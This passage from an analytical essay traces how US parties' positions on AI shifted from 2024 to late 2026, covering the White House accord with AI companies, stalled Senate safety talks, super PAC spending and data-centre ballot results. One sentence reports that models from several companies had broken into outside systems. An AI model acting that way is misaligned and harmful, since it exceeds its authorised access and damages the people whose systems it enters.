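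Trump singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce "false results". He kept to the framing of 2024, treating a rule against disparate impact in hiring and housing as a demand for political distortion. The Justice Department later challenged part of the law in court. But Trump asked his advisers to leave child safety laws out of the national rules they would propose to Congress, probably because of what had happened to the moratorium.

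Some Democrats were willing to consider preemption in return for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had sponsored the 2024 bill on the AI Safety Institute. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

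Views on preemption do not split along party lines because preemption can be traded for a national law. A company that faces 50 sets of state rules will accept a moderate national law to replace them, and legislators who want a strong national law can offer preemption to get it. Whether the trade is good depends on what the national law requires, and limiting preemption to three years reduces the harm if the trade turns out to be bad.

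### An accord in place of a law

In September 2026, models from several companies had recently broken into outside systems and company leaders were calling for slower development, but the administration kept to the position it had taken in Paris. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

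On September 29, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies and presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. The companies agreed to four levels of checks on their work, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The document mentions possible laws or regulations but doesn't describe any.

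David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". Harris had said much the same in London in 2023 about the companies' voluntary promises to the Biden administration.

The accord fits badly with the Republican warnings of 2024 about regulatory capture. Cruz had accused companies of helping to write the rules that would govern them. Franzen, citing Semafor, notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that became the accord. The accord does not bind anyone, so it cannot do much to restrain the signatories. A defender could say that Zuckerberg's role is harmless because the accord cannot keep out a competitor either.

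On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Franzen points out that the order changed the government's terminology without establishing that any system had surpassed human intelligence. The change may still affect the debate over banning superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban use the word for systems that do not yet exist. If it comes to cover every chatbot, their proposal will sound absurd to anyone who uses one.

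Trump's change since 2024 is clearest in his response that month to new warnings from the industry. During the campaign he had called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there was, but now he said, according to Basu, that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". He has not abandoned every concern, since his earlier fear was mostly about deepfakes and he signed the Take It Down Act, but he no longer presents AI as something to fear.

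### The Senate talks

The September warnings did persuade some legislators. Dozens of AI bills were already before Congress, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, notes. They differed a great deal:

- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, twice the maximum in the 2024 bill from Romney's group.
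- John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan, under which companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and report them.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for a committee from both parties with the power to subpoena companies.

Senate negotiators also had a draft that went well beyond reporting. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

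Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, was negotiating with Klobuchar. In 2024 he had called existential dangers theoretical and led opposition to a voluntary testing institute. The negotiations do not prove that he changed his mind about the danger, since he had wanted to override state laws for more than a year and a safety bill was the most likely way to get Democratic votes for an override.

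The talks failed before the election. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the time for action was almost over. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found legislators more willing to regulate than before but no quick way to a law. By the end of the month, the only AI bill Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was "frustrated" at having no agreement with Democrats and said the committee could take up a bill only in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

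Republicans outside the administration were still divided over catastrophic risk. Hawley was investigating the "existential risk" from AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and said Congress should not rush into rules it did not understand, though he wanted a meeting with the companies. In Michigan, both Senate candidates thought AI was moving too fast. The Republican, Mike Rogers, an ally of Trump, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency for AI.

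Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains the autumn of 2026 fairly well up to this point. There was a series of shocks, and then presidents, party leaders and candidates took over a subject that specialists had mostly handled. But this attention had not yet produced a burst of new policy. A president who opposes new rules can veto them, and each party can block the other in the Senate.

### The midterms

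Voters elected the whole House and about a third of the Senate on November 3, 2026, and Democrats won both chambers. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats gained seven Senate seats, giving them at least 54, and won about 255 House seats.

Democrats cannot pass an AI law with these majorities unless some Republicans join them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats with 54 would need at least six more. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House. Democrats can still hold hearings and demand documents from the companies and the administration.

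#### The AI industry's money

AI companies and investors spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats through super PACs, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Two networks took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose largest donors included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state ones. Public First, which had substantial backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Each had one arm supporting Republicans and another supporting Democrats, so neither was aligned with a single party.

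Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest contest in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on powerful AI models, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. The industry's money may have caused Bores's defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described the day's primaries as evidence that the spending had not silenced candidates who supported regulation.

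The networks were more cautious after that. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) put the share of their direct spending that had gone to contested general election races at only 5 percent. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Republican Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans either network supported in close races also lost, as did many Republicans neither supported.

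The networks' advertisements largely avoided AI policy, the subject they were trying to influence (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). They are therefore a poor test of what voters think about it. A viewer who saw an advertisement about a candidate's character could not tell that AI investors had paid for it because of the candidate's views on preemption.

#### Data centres on the ballot

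Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, got far more attention. Voters decided 41 local ballot questions about them, and the side against development won 40, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. In the one exception, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to require a review of such projects. (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, counted two exceptions.)

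Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said he saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. At least so far, then, data centres are quite unlike the issues in Carmines and Stimson's theory, because politicians have divided over them but voters have not.

Republican and Democratic politicians are far apart on data centres. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour) on five subjects. In Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Republicans average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on the other four subjects, which were safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Similar averages can hide deep disagreements within each party, but one would expect a wider gap if catastrophic risk had already become a partisan issue like guns.

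In exit polls cited by Reason, a majority of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republican voters did not want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### Why the results do not isolate AI's effect

Other surveys gave AI much less weight than the exit polls did, largely because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted by Mills, found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. In an NBC News poll before the election, 3 percent called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. A voter who must choose one issue will usually name the economy, but a voter asked about major factors can name the economy, health care and data centres. Many people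 opposed data centres, but very few voted mainly for that reason.

Voters could also have called data centres a major factor for different reasons, such as concern about electricity bills, jobs or human extinction.

People who opposed data centres mostly voted for Democrats, but this does not show that the issue won Democrats any votes. If 100 voters are split evenly between the parties, and 40 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans oppose a local data centre, then 57 percent of opponents vote Democratic even though nobody has changed sides. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a more direct measure, a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. But Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns on the subject, and voters may have preferred Democrats on data centres because they already preferred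 them in general. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) found that voters favoured Democrats on every issue except immigration and cared most about the economy.

Newsweek's figures on defeated Republicans have a similar weakness. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as losing, 13 (87 percent) had records in favour of AI. That share means little without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of them also had such records, favouring AI made almost no difference.

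Evidence from advertising is no clearer. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason magazine suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Campaigns may also have raised the subject mostly in difficult districts, where their candidates would have done worse anyway.

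Reason's explanation fits what happened in Texas, where leaders were following voters rather than voters taking cues from their party. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes how the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia took a hard line on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of them.

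### From equity to electricity bills

Democrats talked about AI much more in 2026 than in 2024, and they focused on different harms. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, by Newsweek's count. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused his opponent of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. In Michigan, El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of his campaign and tied it to jobs and the cost of living. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, said the election was about "costs and corruption".

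This frame has all four of Entman's parts. The problem is higher bills and threatened jobs. The cause is companies that build data centres with tax breaks and the politicians who help them. The moral judgement is that ordinary people are paying for someone else's profits, and the remedy is to make the companies pay or to stop the building. Harris had also blamed companies that put profit first and wanted AI's burdens and benefits to be shared fairly. But she had described patients, prisoners and abused women, while the Democrats of 2026 mostly described people who pay electricity bills.

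The new framing can appeal to voters of any race or party because any of them can receive a higher bill, and a Republican opponent cannot easily call a complaint about bills "woke". But the framing has less to do with AI models. A cheaper, cleaner data centre could still run a résumé screener that rejects qualified women, or a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Safety was the other growing concern. Basu reported in September that congressional Democrats agreed on the urgency of the problem but not on what to do. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a priority. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. This was a considerable change from August 2024, when Zoe Lofgren objected to SB 1047 because it focused on "hypothetical existential risks".

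Democrats continued to oppose algorithmic discrimination but emphasized it less. Edward Markey, who had urged Harris to keep civil rights in AI policy, reintroduced a bill on biased algorithms in December 2025. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law, won a House seat in the midterms by defeating the Republican Gabe Evans. But Colorado's Democrats had removed the law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination six months before the midterms, and the subject hardly appears in accounts of the party's national campaign. The shift was probably partly a reaction to Trump. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had argued that political dynamics were moving the parties' positions on AI more than ideology was. Once Trump championed the AI industry, Democrats had a reason to attack it regardless of their views about bias.

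Democrats had less to offer as a remedy. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted he did not think there was yet "a robust policy response" to workers' fears. He also opposed a national ban on data centres, because some places want the investment.

### The alignments compared

"Held" in the table means that the position was still recognisable in December 2026, even if it had not become law.

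| Alignment in 2024 | By December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans opposed "woke AI" and new rules on algorithmic discrimination | Held | Trump set neutrality terms for models the government buys and attacked Colorado's discrimination law |
| Democrats treated discrimination and catastrophe as parts of one safety problem | Weakened | Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination; the 2026 campaign was mostly about bills, jobs and safety |
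| Trump described AI as frightening | Reversed | He dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as being about things that "won't happen" |
| Vance suspected that companies wanted safety rules to protect themselves | Held | He repeated the charge in Paris in 2025, and in 2026, IANS reported, he compared the companies' requests for regulation to "a Trojan horse" |
| Cruz resisted broad federal action on catastrophic risk | Weakened | He negotiated a safety bill with Klobuchar, without reaching agreement |
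| Republicans were divided over catastrophic risk | Held | Hawley and Rogers wanted restraint; Trump and Johnson rejected new rules or a moratorium |
| Safety testing could win Republican support if it was separate from equity | Held | The renamed institute kept its tests; Thune worked with Klobuchar on mandatory ones |
| Leading California Democrats resisted a law on catastrophic risk | Weakened | Newsom signed SB 53; congressional Democrats called for urgent action |
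| Andreessen and Horowitz put their political weight behind Trump | Weakened | Their super PAC network supported candidates from both parties |
| AI mattered little to how people voted | Weakened | Most voters in exit polls called AI data centres a crucial or major factor, though only 1 percent in another poll said AI drove their vote |
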